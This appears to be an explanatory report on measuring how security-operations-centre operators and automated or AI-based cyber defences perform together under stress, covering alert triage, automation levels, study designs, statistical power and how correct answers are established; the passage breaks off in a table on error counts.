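# Measuring how well human operators and automated cyber defences work together under stress

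## What operators decide when cyber defence is automated

Cyber defence means protecting an organisation's computers, accounts and networks by detecting attacks, stopping them and repairing the damage. In larger organisations this is the job of a security operations centre (SOC), a term for both the team and its workplace. Software now does much of the routine work. It watches for suspicious activity, sorts what it finds and, in some products, disconnects a computer from the network without human approval. Operators are the people who review the alerts or supervise the automated defence, often while tired and short of time. Measuring how well operators and software work together requires knowing which decisions operators still make, and these differ from one step of the work to the next.

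### The path of an alert

Suppose a laptop in a company's finance department starts encrypting files on a shared drive at three in the morning. The cause may be ransomware, which locks files so that an attacker can demand payment, or it may be a badly configured backup tool. Monitoring software on the laptop detects the pattern and raises an alert that something looks suspicious. Other alerts come from network sensors and from the security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from across the organisation and runs detection rules over them. For *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) surveyed 444 practitioners on behalf of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of these, 86% said that alerts from this kind of monitoring software trigger a response from their team, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users.

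Operators decide which detection rules to run before any alert appears. If they switch a rule off, an attack that only that rule would have caught produces no alert. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for security operations. Forty per cent had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts.

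Other software usually screens the alert before an operator sees it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates this screening from detection because screening works only on existing alerts. The software suppresses alerts that look harmless, ranks the rest and groups related ones into a single incident. In the example, it might group the laptop's alert with an alert about an odd login on the same employee's account an hour earlier.

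The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the alert is a real attack that needs further work. A junior ("tier 1") operator in the SOC normally does this, and either closes the alert or escalates it. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, 100,000 alerts contain ten real ones. A screening tool that caught all ten and wrongly passed 1% of the harmless alerts would still give operators about a thousand false alarms. The share of real attacks will differ elsewhere, and it depends on whether alerts are counted before or after screening, but their rarity explains why operators spend so much of a shift checking false alarms.

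It also explains why alerts wait in a queue. In Kohgadai's survey, an alert waited 55 minutes on average before anyone picked it up (the median was 23), and a thorough investigation took another 75 (median near 45). The average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored later turned out to matter. So some alerts are never judged to be either an attack or harmless.

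If the operator on duty escalates the laptop's alert, a more experienced colleague works out how far the attacker has got and chooses how to contain the attack, for example by isolating the computer or disabling the employee's account. Software can do either within moments, but the operator weighs the spread of the attack against the harm containment would cause, which is small for one laptop at night and large for the payroll server on payday. During recovery, software can restore files and reconnect machines, while the operator decides when a machine is clean enough to go back on the network and whether the containment was a mistake that should be undone.

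The usual argument for taking the operator out of some of these steps is speed. Kohgadai cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that a criminal intruder takes an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others, known as the "breakout" time. That figure comes from one company's private data, and another vendor's figure is 34 minutes, but by either figure the average alert is still waiting when the intruder moves on.

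### Scripts, trained defenders and language-model agents

The oldest kind of automated response is the playbook, a script written in advance that might, for example, block an address and isolate a machine when a certain type of alert occurs on a certain type of machine. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, report that SOCs run such scripts for routine events like phishing, but that the rigid rules fail to adapt to new attack patterns. A playbook is easy to test because it behaves the same way every time. It typically fails in cases its author didn't anticipate, where it may do nothing.

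Reinforcement learning replaces the written rules with trial and error. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) explain the method in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*. The defending software takes an action in a simulated network, such as isolating a machine. The simulation then returns the new state of the network and a number, the reward, that measures how well things went. A second program adjusts the defender so that well-rewarded choices become more likely. After many rounds, the defender can learn to pick its own responses. Researchers call the simulations "gyms", and the best known, the Australian CybORG, has been used for a series of public competitions called the CAGE Challenges.

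A defender of this kind learns the network it trained on. The same report, in the edition from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that such agents struggled when the attacker's tactics or the simulated network changed slightly, and that it was not even clear how to add a device to the network a trained agent defends. The report found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use as of June 2023.

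The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) set out to narrow that gap for military equipment. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, paid for it. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the building of the defenders, and QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* describes that company's separate job of testing them. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* gives the aim as "self-defending, self-recovering concepts" for military platforms, aspiring to "Full Auto" defence. More concretely, the programme was to produce a demonstrator that could respond to attacks by itself in a military setting, to build up the relevant skills among British suppliers, and to find out what machine learning can and cannot do in this field. It placed more than 100 tasks with suppliers, worth over £20 million, and ended in March 2025. (The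 newsletter counts four years; Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) dates the start to March 2022, although Dstl's *Python Developers to Support the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Project* (2021) shows work under way the previous October.)

ARCD's suppliers demonstrated autonomous defence on a stand-in for a Royal Navy ship's control system. But the outputs that Frazer-Nash thought ready for use in the final year were tools to support human defenders. The programme also built prototypes of human-machine teaming and tried different degrees of autonomy with military users to see which they would trust. The 2025 article mentions those trials but doesn't give their results.

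Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, arrived in SOCs after most of this work had begun. Unlike a playbook, an agent picks its own next step. *Agentic SOC explained*, an overview by the vendor Vectra AI, describes an agent that forms a hypothesis about an alert, chooses what evidence to fetch, revises the hypothesis and ends with a verdict and a written rationale. For the finance laptop, it might look up the odd login, then check whether any backup job runs at three. An agent can handle cases nobody scripted, but it can also write a fluent rationale for a wrong verdict or give different verdicts on identical evidence.

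The performance of these agents depends heavily on the task. Vectra AI cites a July 2026 benchmark, SecRespond, in which 23 language models worked through ten simulated networks. The models reliably found the problems that alerts pointed to, but none completely detected and repaired the intrusion on any network. In another test, SIR-Bench, a cloud provider's researchers scored their own agent on 794 cases. It recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases. Judging an alert is a much smaller task than fully repairing an intrusion. Newer models may well do better at both, so these scores are best read as results from the time of testing.

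### Degrees and stages of automation

An autonomous defender is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions without a human approving each one. An organisation can also involve humans more or less than this.

With approval before each action, the software proposes an action and waits for an operator to approve it. Practitioners call this having a human "in the loop". Mohsin and colleagues give the example of a platform that prepares to isolate an infected machine but needs an operator's confirmation if the machine is a critical server. With supervision, or a human "on the loop", the software acts while an operator watches and can stop or reverse the action. With no human in the decision, the software handles the whole case and people audit a sample of cases afterwards. A referral is when the software passes a decision to a human before acting, and an intervention is when a human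 stops, changes or reverses what the software does.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" can be unreliable. Mohsin and colleagues title one of their five levels of autonomy "Human-in-the-Loop" but describe operators at that level as on the loop. It is safer to ask what the operator can do, and by when. For example, if isolating a laptop takes two seconds, a supervisor with the power to stop it can in practice only undo it.

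Mohsin and colleagues also propose a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the operators' trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Human involvement is the remainder, H = 1 − A. For a task with complexity 0.5, risk 0.8 and equal weights of 0.5, trust of 0.2 gives autonomy of 0.48, which in their scheme means acting with approval. Trust of 0.6 gives 0.74, which means acting under supervision. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but it has the awkward consequence that autonomy is 1 at full trust, however risky the task.

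A deeper problem with using one scale is that more automation at one stage of a job does not have to mean less human control at another, although H = 1 − A implies that it does. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a machine independently performing a function that a human used to perform. A job contains many functions, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They argued that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A SOC might leave log gathering wholly to software, share the analysis, and keep the choice of containment for a person, who then has as much control over that decision as before and is better informed.

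The distinction matters for testing because two SOCs can both require approval but give the operator different tasks. In one, the operator handling the finance laptop's case sees the login history, the file activity and two possible explanations. In the other, the operator sees "ransomware, 94%" above a button marked "isolate" and is asked only to agree. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to judge automation first by its effects on people, including mental workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of errors.

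### What the software does in 2026

Unattended containment is already an ordinary commercial feature. Microsoft's Defender security product includes "automatic attack disruption", which combines signals from devices, accounts and email into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls, and then isolates the machines or disables the accounts without prior approval. In the example, the operator would find the laptop already cut off and a yellow banner on the incident page. The operator would still have to investigate, repair and reconnect the laptop, and undo the action if it was wrong.

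Microsoft states that it keeps confidence in these containments, meaning the share of detections that prove to be real (precision), at 99% or higher. Up to one in a hundred may therefore hit something harmless. Precision also excludes attacks the software never acts on, which are left to the operators.

People could easily misjudge what the software will do under a given setting. Administrators can put a group of devices on Microsoft's "semi" automation level, which requires approval for changes to core folders, but attack disruption still goes ahead without approval, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. Only the "no automated response" setting exempts the devices from attack disruption.

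Organisations are more cautious with the newer AI tools. About 100 of Kohgadai's 250 respondents (40%) ran AI in their SOC. Among these, 44% let the AI recommend actions for a human to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, 13% extended that to medium-risk actions, and 13% confined it to reading and sorting. None gave it full autonomy, and 57% had a human review every verdict before closing the case. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them a defined part of the SOC's work. Crowley's 79% is higher than Kohgadai's 40% partly because it includes analysts who pick up a tool on their own.

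AI agents therefore still commonly need human approval before they act, and they act unattended only in narrow classes of case. In Kohgadai's survey, 44% of AI users estimated that the AI's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's 70 to 89% of the time. At those rates, an equally experienced reviewer would object to roughly one to three verdicts in ten. How much protection approval gives depends on whether reviewers do object, including late in a long shift, and that needs to be tested.

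### Stress, workload and fatigue

Stress, workload and fatigue could each change the answer, but people confuse them in everyday speech. Stress is the reaction to threat or pressure, as when an operator believes that the company's files are disappearing and expects to be blamed. Workload is the mental effort that a task demands, such as following six incidents at once. Fatigue is tiredness from lost sleep or hours of watching. An operator can have any one without the others. For example, a quiet night shift tires people even though their workload is low, and a single alert can badly frighten a rested operator. Each condition therefore needs its own questionnaire or instrument.

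Stress, overload and fatigue could affect operators' decisions differently. A stressed operator might isolate a server on thin evidence, to be safe, or might settle on the first explanation and stop looking for others. Overload changes how operators work through the alert queue. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, or rely on the tool's own severity score, and a patient attacker can go unnoticed among the alerts they skip. Fatigue is expected to reduce accuracy slowly. Ndichu and colleagues write this loss as ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(0) is accuracy at the start of the shift and Q(t) is accuracy after t hours. The evidence they cite for this decline is mostly analysts' own impressions.

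The field's preferred term, "alert fatigue", further blurs the distinction between fatigue and overload. Ndichu and colleagues apply it when too many alerts go uninvestigated, when operators call too many harmless alerts malicious, or when accuracy falls too far during a shift. An overloaded team would meet this definition even if its members weren't tired.

### Three questions for a test

The simplest question about an operator in this position is whether they decide correctly. Answering it requires a set of cases whose correct answers were established independently of both the operator and the machine, because the two can agree and both be wrong.

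Even when an operator and software make mostly correct decisions together, the pairing may not be worthwhile. Suppose the software alone is right in 90 cases out of 100, the operator alone in 80, and the two together in 85. The software has improved the operator's decisions, but the organisation would have done better using the software alone. Researchers call it complementarity when a team outperforms each of its members, and a test can detect it only by measuring each member alone as well as the pair.

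As software increasingly acts first and people supervise, it matters more whether operators step in at the right moments. An average over all cases can hide this, because a few interventions may account for most of the harm. If an operator reconnects a finance laptop, convinced that it was only running a backup job, the quality of that decision depends on what was actually running and what the operator could have known at the time.

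## Choosing the test setting, the participants and the comparison

To score an operator's decision to reconnect the finance laptop, a researcher has to know what was running on it. In a staged test the researcher knows, having put the attack or the backup job there, but in a working SOC often nobody does. The more closely a setting resembles the job, the harder it therefore tends to be to establish the correct answers, and the choice of setting largely determines which questions a test can answer.

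### Four settings

| Setting | Realism | Control | Ground truth | Cost | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified game | Low: a small simulated network, few possible actions | High: the same attack can run again | Complete at every step | Low | How do people adjust when the attacker or the machine changes? |
| Simulated triage | Moderate: realistic alerts, no live network behind them | High | Known for each alert, if the labels are sound | Low to moderate | Do operators judge alerts more accurately with the machine? |
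| Live exercise | High: teams defend working systems against live attackers | Limited | Organisers know the attacks they planned, but not everything that follows | Very high | Can a team use the machine while an attack unfolds? |
| Working SOC | Full | Low | Mostly missing, unless researchers add it | Months of access and trust | Do operators take up the machine, and how does their work change? |

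A game reduces defence to a few moves, such as inspecting, isolating or restoring a machine. The software holds the full state of the network, so a researcher can study an intervention by rerunning the attack to see what would have happened without it. Researchers have also used games with human players to compare teams with their individual members. But a game leaves out most of the work of investigating what is happening, and scores may not carry over to a richer setting. Automated defenders have this problem too. In the ARCD programme, QinetiQ evaluated trained defenders in a simulator, moved the best one to a more realistic environment, and found differences in how the two environments were configured.

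In simulated triage, operators work through prepared alerts and give a verdict on each. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an open platform for such experiments, with true and false alarms from a university's intrusion detection systems, and notes that few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance existed at the time. Bono (2025) reports a later example, a randomized trial of a Microsoft phishing triage tool, in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*.

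Simulated triage also lets the researcher keep the AI's behaviour constant. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) used a fixed template to generate the AI's advice, so that all participants got advice based on the same logic. If the advice had varied, a difference between two participants might have come from the AI. The alerts mixed patterns from threat data with synthetic harmless events. With this mix, participants may learn to recognise which events are synthetic instead of which are malicious.

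Live exercises let researchers watch a whole team contain an attack and recover from it without endangering a real organisation. The Stack (2022) reports that Locked Shields 2022, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn organised, had 24 defending teams of 50 people, over 5,500 virtual systems and 8,000 attacks. Organisers are unlikely to repeat an exercise of that size so that a researcher can test another condition. But an exercise does give many teams the same problem. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* used one in which 17 teams received the same scenario and orders, and compared their plans with those of an AI agent.

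The case for studying operators in a working SOC is that much of what they know is tacit, meaning they have never put it into words. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* that researchers who do the job themselves find problems that the analysts don't always recognise. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues took a middle course by running experiments in a commercial SOC, where professional junior analysts thought aloud as they investigated alerts.

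Records from many SOCs provide broader but less detailed evidence. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, compared 89 organisations that adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant, with 88 similar ones that did not. By the third month, the time taken to resolve an incident had fallen about 30% at the adopters relative to the others. The first two months showed no clear difference, and the third month's result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Organisations also chose whether to adopt, so a SOC with a bigger budget might have bought the assistant and hired more analysts at the same time, which could also shorten resolution times. The study measured only time, so quickly dismissing a real attack as harmless would count as faster resolution.

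Researchers can test a real SOC by planting attacks whose details they already know. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for this. The tool keeps a library of recorded network traffic from different phases of an attack, joins several recordings into a complete attack, rewrites the addresses so that the SOC's own machines appear to be the victims, and replays the result into the SOC's sensors. The analysts see ordinary alerts, and the researchers then compare the analysts' reports with the injected attack.

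To test whether the method could detect a small change, Rosso and colleagues asked 124 master's students to act as junior analysts on a university's SOC equipment. The students worked in 63 groups, usually pairs. The researchers randomly gave each group either the standard set of 19,731 detection rules or a version with 2,753 of them removed. Most of the removed rules covered things a university tolerates, such as chat software. Of the two injected attacks, one set off many alerts and the other set off only a single high-priority alert. Groups with the reduced rule set had about three times the odds of reporting the single-alert attack (p = 0.03), but there was no clear difference for the attack with many alerts.

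The students knew that at least one attack was coming, unlike operators on a normal shift, and faced no penalty for false reports. Only 48 of their 162 reports described an injected attack. The other 114 may have included real attacks, because Rosso and colleagues could not guarantee that the background traffic was free of them. Injecting attacks therefore provides ground truth only for the injected cases.

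### What to compare with what

A test of complementarity needs results for the human alone, the machine alone and the two together. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a briefing for US defence testers, recommends measuring all three because nobody can predict a team's performance from how its members perform separately. It adds that measuring mission success is not enough, since a team can succeed despite a weakness that would make it fail next time.

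Many comparisons omit one of the three conditions: humans alone, AI alone, or both together. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t* describes a vendor's study of 148 security professionals who investigated alerts either manually or with AI. This design can show that the AI helped the humans, but without an AI-only condition it can't show whether the humans improved on what the AI would have done alone.

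The three also have to face the same cases. *SIR-Bench* (2026) compares its agent's 97.1% detection rate with a range of 85 to 90% for experienced human analysts, but the human range comes from general SOC data, not from people who worked on the benchmark. The mix of cases matters because the agent's 73.4% success rate at dismissing harmless cases fell to 61% for those that resembled password guessing, so a SOC with many such alerts would see a worse result from the same agent. The human range could also change with the mix of cases.

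The machine-alone condition needs its own baselines when the defender is autonomous. QinetiQ compared the network with neither attack nor defence, the network under attack, the defender's ability to restore it, and the defender's effect when there was no attack. A test made up entirely of attacks would miss the damage done by a defender that isolates the payroll server when there is no attack. Tests of operators also need quiet periods in which the right decision is to do nothing.

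"Human alone" has to mean an operator with the usual tools but without the machine under test, because an operator without any software could not see the network. Researchers also have to decide whether those tools include a chatbot. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a "human baseline" from 420 online workers who were allowed to use AI tools, provided they did not rely on them exclusively. This may fairly reflect how people now work, but a team that fails to beat a baseline of people with some AI might still beat people without any.

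Researchers should randomly assign operators to work with or without the automated defence. If operators choose for themselves, the keenest or most overloaded may take it, and any difference in results between the groups may come from those traits instead of the defence. Random assignment tends to make the groups more alike in keenness and workload as the number of operators grows.

Alternatively, every operator can work under both conditions, which removes differences in skill between people but makes order matter. Suppose an operator scores 70 out of 100 alone, the machine adds 10 points, and practice adds 5 to whatever comes second. If everyone works alone first, the scores are 70 and 85, and the machine seems to add 15. Counterbalancing means half the operators start with the machine. They score 80 with it and then 75 alone, a difference of 5, and the average of 15 and 5 is the correct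 10. The researcher should swap the sets of cases between conditions in the same way, in case one set is easier.

Counterbalancing fails if operators learn something from the machine that they still use when working alone. Suppose those who start with the machine learn a trick from its explanations that later adds 4 points to their score without it. They now score 80 with the machine and 79 alone, so the two groups' differences are 15 and 1, and the average is 8. This understates the machine's benefit, because the machine also raised the scores it is compared with. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023), which is about medical trials, recommends switching groups between conditions as the most efficient design for a fixed number of groups, but not where there is a risk of such carry-over. That risk is obvious with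 a machine that writes explanations.

### Students, online workers and professionals

Professionals are scarce and expensive, so many experiments use students. Whether this matters depends on the task. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reviews evidence that novices rely on superficial cues where experts understand how a system behaves, but argues that the difference shows only in long work on large, difficult problems. Consistent with that, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) found that experienced security professionals had no clear advantage over security-trained students at assessing software vulnerabilities, a well-defined and fairly new kind of task.

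Direct comparisons are easy to misread. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 students with 42 professional programmers at fixing bugs in the same program, and the students did better. But the students had ten minutes per bug (40 minutes for four) and no interruptions, while the professionals had seven and a half minutes per bug (45 minutes for six) and three interruptions from a simulated customer or manager. The students had also just been trained in fixing bugs. The design cannot separate the effects of participant type, time pressure, interruptions and training.

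Triage depends on knowledge of the particular network, which neither a degree nor general experience provides. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) describes a university SOC where analysts closed as harmless many alerts that an AI tool had marked as uncertain. Fifteen of these were about the same kind of encrypted tunnel. Each tunnel looked suspicious on its own, but the analysts, most of whom were students themselves, knew that students at that university routinely set them up. A professional from a bank would not have known this, and professionals tested on an invented company's alerts don't know what is normal on its network either. Test materials should therefore include a briefing on what is normal on the network, and researchers should report how long participants have worked on similar networks.

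Online workers are less like real operators, and they may not be answering for themselves. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of submissions. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for nearly two thirds of the AI-assisted submissions.

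An average of 1% across all kinds of study is reassuring, but it may not hold for a technical task that workers feel unqualified to do. Researchers would also struggle to catch workers using AI, because the platform's detector covers only open-ended answers and a triage verdict is a choice between "attack" and "harmless". Researchers paid for all 60 decided submissions in which a worker had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions. A researcher who needs a true human-alone group is better off supervising it, as Romano and colleagues did when they banned AI and watched their participants work.

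Results from students carry over best to professionals when the study compares two conditions. The SAIBERSOC experiment is decent evidence that irrelevant alerts can hide a quiet attack, but the students' detection rate is not a reliable estimate of the rate in a professional SOC. Even differences between conditions can mislead if the machine helps beginners more than experts, and the only way to find out is to include some experts.

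### Six teams at Cyber Coalition 2022

The best-known attempt to test an autonomous defender with human teams took place at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia in November 2022. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes how six teams each had to keep a network and the simulated power grid that supplied it running, while stopping the others from doing the same. The organisers randomly chose three teams to receive a prototype of the agent, and judged its value by the teams' own reports and by total system uptime.

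Argonne National Laboratory, which built the prototype, adds that the teams worked remotely from different countries and that none knew the scenario or the networks beforehand. Critical systems could fail if the power was out for more than ten minutes. Despite the prototype's name, Argonne describes software that collected data, mapped how attacks, traffic and systems were related, and advised users what to do next, so the experiment mostly tested advice.

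All six teams kept their grids online, so the exercise was too easy to show a difference on that measure, a problem known as a ceiling effect. Blakely and colleagues' summary of the findings covers what to improve in the prototype's automated responses, its interactions with operators and the design of future exercises.

With only six teams, even a harder exercise could hardly have settled whether the prototype made a difference. If it made none, each team's uptime would have been the same in either group, and chance would have determined only which three teams got the prototype. There are (6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20 ways to choose three teams out of six. An exact permutation test calculates the difference between the groups for all 20 and finds what fraction are at least as large as the observed difference. The best possible result for the prototype is that its three teams have the three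 highest uptimes. Only one of the 20 choices gives that result, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. A two-sided test also counts the choice in which the prototype's teams have the three lowest uptimes, so its lowest possible p-value is 0.10.

A permutation test comparing three teams with three others can't give a p-value below 0.05 (one-sided) or 0.10 (two-sided), however large the difference in uptime. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but it assumes that uptimes are normally distributed, and six teams are too few to check that assumption.

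With four teams on each side, there are 70 ways to assign the teams, and the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/70, or about 0.03. This is why Hemming and Taljaard give eight groups as the minimum. Eight is a bare minimum because p falls below 0.05 only if every team with the machine beats every team without it. The next most extreme result gives 4/70, or 0.057. Twenty-four teams, as at Locked Shields, allow about 2.7 million assignments.

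Adding people to each team doesn't solve this, because teammates share a leader, a network and habits, so their results resemble each other. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if teammates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With m people in each team, a study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many participants as it would if their results were independent. For six SOCs with 20 operators each and a ρ of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the 120 operators provide about as much information as 62 independent ones. Beyond a certain point, extra members add almost nothing. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* gives the example of a study with 15 groups on each side, designed to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. With the same ρ, its chance of detecting that rise never exceeds about 62%, however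 large the groups are.

Researchers should therefore randomize the smallest unit that they can keep separate. If operators on the same shift share one screen of alerts, that unit is the shift, and counting each operator or alert as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Another way to get more out of six teams is to have each defend two comparable networks, once with the prototype and once without, in an order settled by tossing a coin for each team. That allows 2⁶ = 64 assignments and a smallest two-sided p of about 0.03. (Insisting on exactly three teams in each order would bring the number back down to 20.)

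The Cyber Coalition teams were also attacking each other, so their results depended on one another. If the prototype saved its users time and they used that time to attack, it could have lowered the other teams' uptime without improving anyone's defence. Running the same attacks against a separate copy of the network for each team would avoid this, but the exercise would be less lively.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

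Banstola and colleagues, by contrast, gave up experimental control. Two doctoral students joined the SOC of a large university as junior analysts and worked regular shifts for about 14 months. Drawing on that experience, the researchers built a "Companion", a language-model agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the report an analyst uses to close the ticket (the record of the case). It could look things up but not change anything on the network. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues, who decided for each ticket whether to use it. The researchers analysed 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom accounted for 100 of them.

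Being on site showed the researchers a problem that a laboratory study would probably have missed. In the first four weeks, analysts used the Companion on just three tickets. They did not accept its text summaries of other security services' findings, even though the summaries were correct, because they could not tell a real result from an invented one without looking it up again. The researchers then had the tool attach screenshots of the original pages. Use then grew, and over the last four weeks of the record analysts ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through the Companion.

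The analyst's final report reused some or all of the Companion's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). Analysts kept its verdict less often, on 72 tickets (67%), and its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34, they deleted the action it had proposed. When the verdicts differed, usually either the analyst or the Companion was uncertain. The Companion labelled something malicious that the analyst called benign in only seven cases.

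None of these figures measures accuracy. The analysts had seen the Companion's work before they decided, so their verdicts are not an independent check on it, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge. Where the two agreed, both may have been wrong. Analysts closed as benign 26 of the 40 alerts that the Companion had labelled uncertain. For the tunnel alerts, they were probably using local knowledge to correct an overly cautious label, but the data would look the same if one of the 26 had been a real attack.

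Use of the Companion was also voluntary, so analysts may have brought it tickets they expected it to handle well and kept the strange ones for themselves. To reduce the risk of missed errors, the researchers had offered it only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced. The rates of agreement therefore describe only the tickets these analysts chose to bring, and they average over several versions of the tool, whose instructions and underlying model changed during the study.

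The estimated time saving of 30 to 50% for the three heaviest users rests on even weaker evidence. The Companion logged when analysts loaded and closed a ticket, but no system recorded when they started one by hand, so Banstola and colleagues asked them how long a ticket usually took without the Companion. One analyst estimated 10 to 20 minutes and had a median of 9.9 minutes with the Companion. Another estimated about 15 and had a median of 7.6. The third estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, and had a median of 20.6. The Companion may have saved the third analyst some time if most of those tickets were complex, but it more than doubled the time if they were routine.

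The logged times include interruptions, which make the Companion look slower, so it could save more time than the comparison suggests. All three analysts were sure that it saved them time, and the range of 30 to 50% relies on what they told the researchers afterwards. But people often misjudge how long a familiar task takes them, and these three liked the tool enough to ask for it when it was offline.

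Banstola and colleagues considered a controlled experiment unfeasible because they wanted to disturb the analysts' work as little as possible. They suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets. A SOC willing to go slightly further could have its ticketing system withhold the AI from a random share of tickets and log when work on each ticket starts. This would address both the choice of tickets and the guessed manual times. To measure accuracy, the SOC would still have to mix in some attacks of its own.

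## Scoring the accuracy of operators' decisions

A SOC knows the correct answers for the attacks it plants in the alert queue. It still needs correct answers for the other alerts, and a way to turn several hundred verdicts into a score. The choice of score matters because real attacks are so rare that an operator's accuracy can rise even as they miss more attacks.

### Establishing the correct answers

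Researchers have to decide what counts as an attack before they can label anything. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from a research centre's SOC and distinguished four kinds. In a true attack, the attacker got in or caused damage, while in an attack attempt the attacker tried and failed. A false positive is harmless activity wrongly flagged as an attack. A benign trigger correctly matches a detection rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as a scheduled scan. The 0.01% share of real attacks that Ndichu and colleagues cite comes from this SOC, where at least 27% of alerts came from attempts and 49% were benign triggers. Counting attempts as attacks would therefore make the base rate over two thousand times higher.

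Operators need to know how a study defines a true alarm before they start, because the same case can have two defensible labels. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 working analysts six cases from the analysts' own SOC, after checking the answers against incident records and the SOC's database of machines. Even so, they scored one case, a Windows connectivity check, as a false alarm, while a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic.

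When researchers plant the attacks, they can score operators' decisions against the attack script. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replayed logs of known attacks, matched the resulting alerts to the recorded attack events, and labelled unmatched alerts as benign. It hid the labels from the investigating agent. The benign labels are accurate only if the logs contain no other attacks and the matching catches every alert that the planted attacks cause. Rosso and colleagues matched students' reports to attacks by the attacker's and victim's network addresses. A match shows that the students found the attack, but not that they understood it.

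Without a script, experts have to label the alerts. For *Carbon Filter* (2024), a study of alert-sorting software, expert analysts labelled 7,193 alerts over three months and found that 74 were malicious. Experts should work separately, without seeing the verdicts of the operator or machine under test, and should have more time and information than the operator gets.

The percentage of alerts on which experts agree is a poor check on their labels when attacks are rare. Suppose two experts each call 20 of 1,000 alerts attacks and agree on 970 alerts. That is 97% agreement, but they agree on only five attacks. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

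κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.97, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. Kappa is only 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

When experts disagree, it helps to find out why before taking a vote. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recall that radiologists read the same X-ray differently partly because some demanded more evidence than others before reporting a problem. Security experts can resolve that kind of disagreement with a written definition and a discussion. If they interpret the evidence itself differently, another expert can decide, but researchers should keep the original labels. They can then leave the disputed alerts out of the main score and recalculate it with those alerts labelled each way. If the labels change which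 condition scores better, the test hasn't shown which condition is better.

### Counting errors

Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 alerts, of which 20 are attacks. When calm, the operator catches 16 attacks and escalates 49 harmless alerts. Under stress, the operator catches 13 attacks and escalates about 20 harmless alerts. The table compares these invented results with those of someone who dismisses every alert unread.

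| Measure | Definition | Calm | Under stress | Dismisses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | Attacks called harmless | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Hit rate (H), or recall | Share of attacks called attacks | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 |
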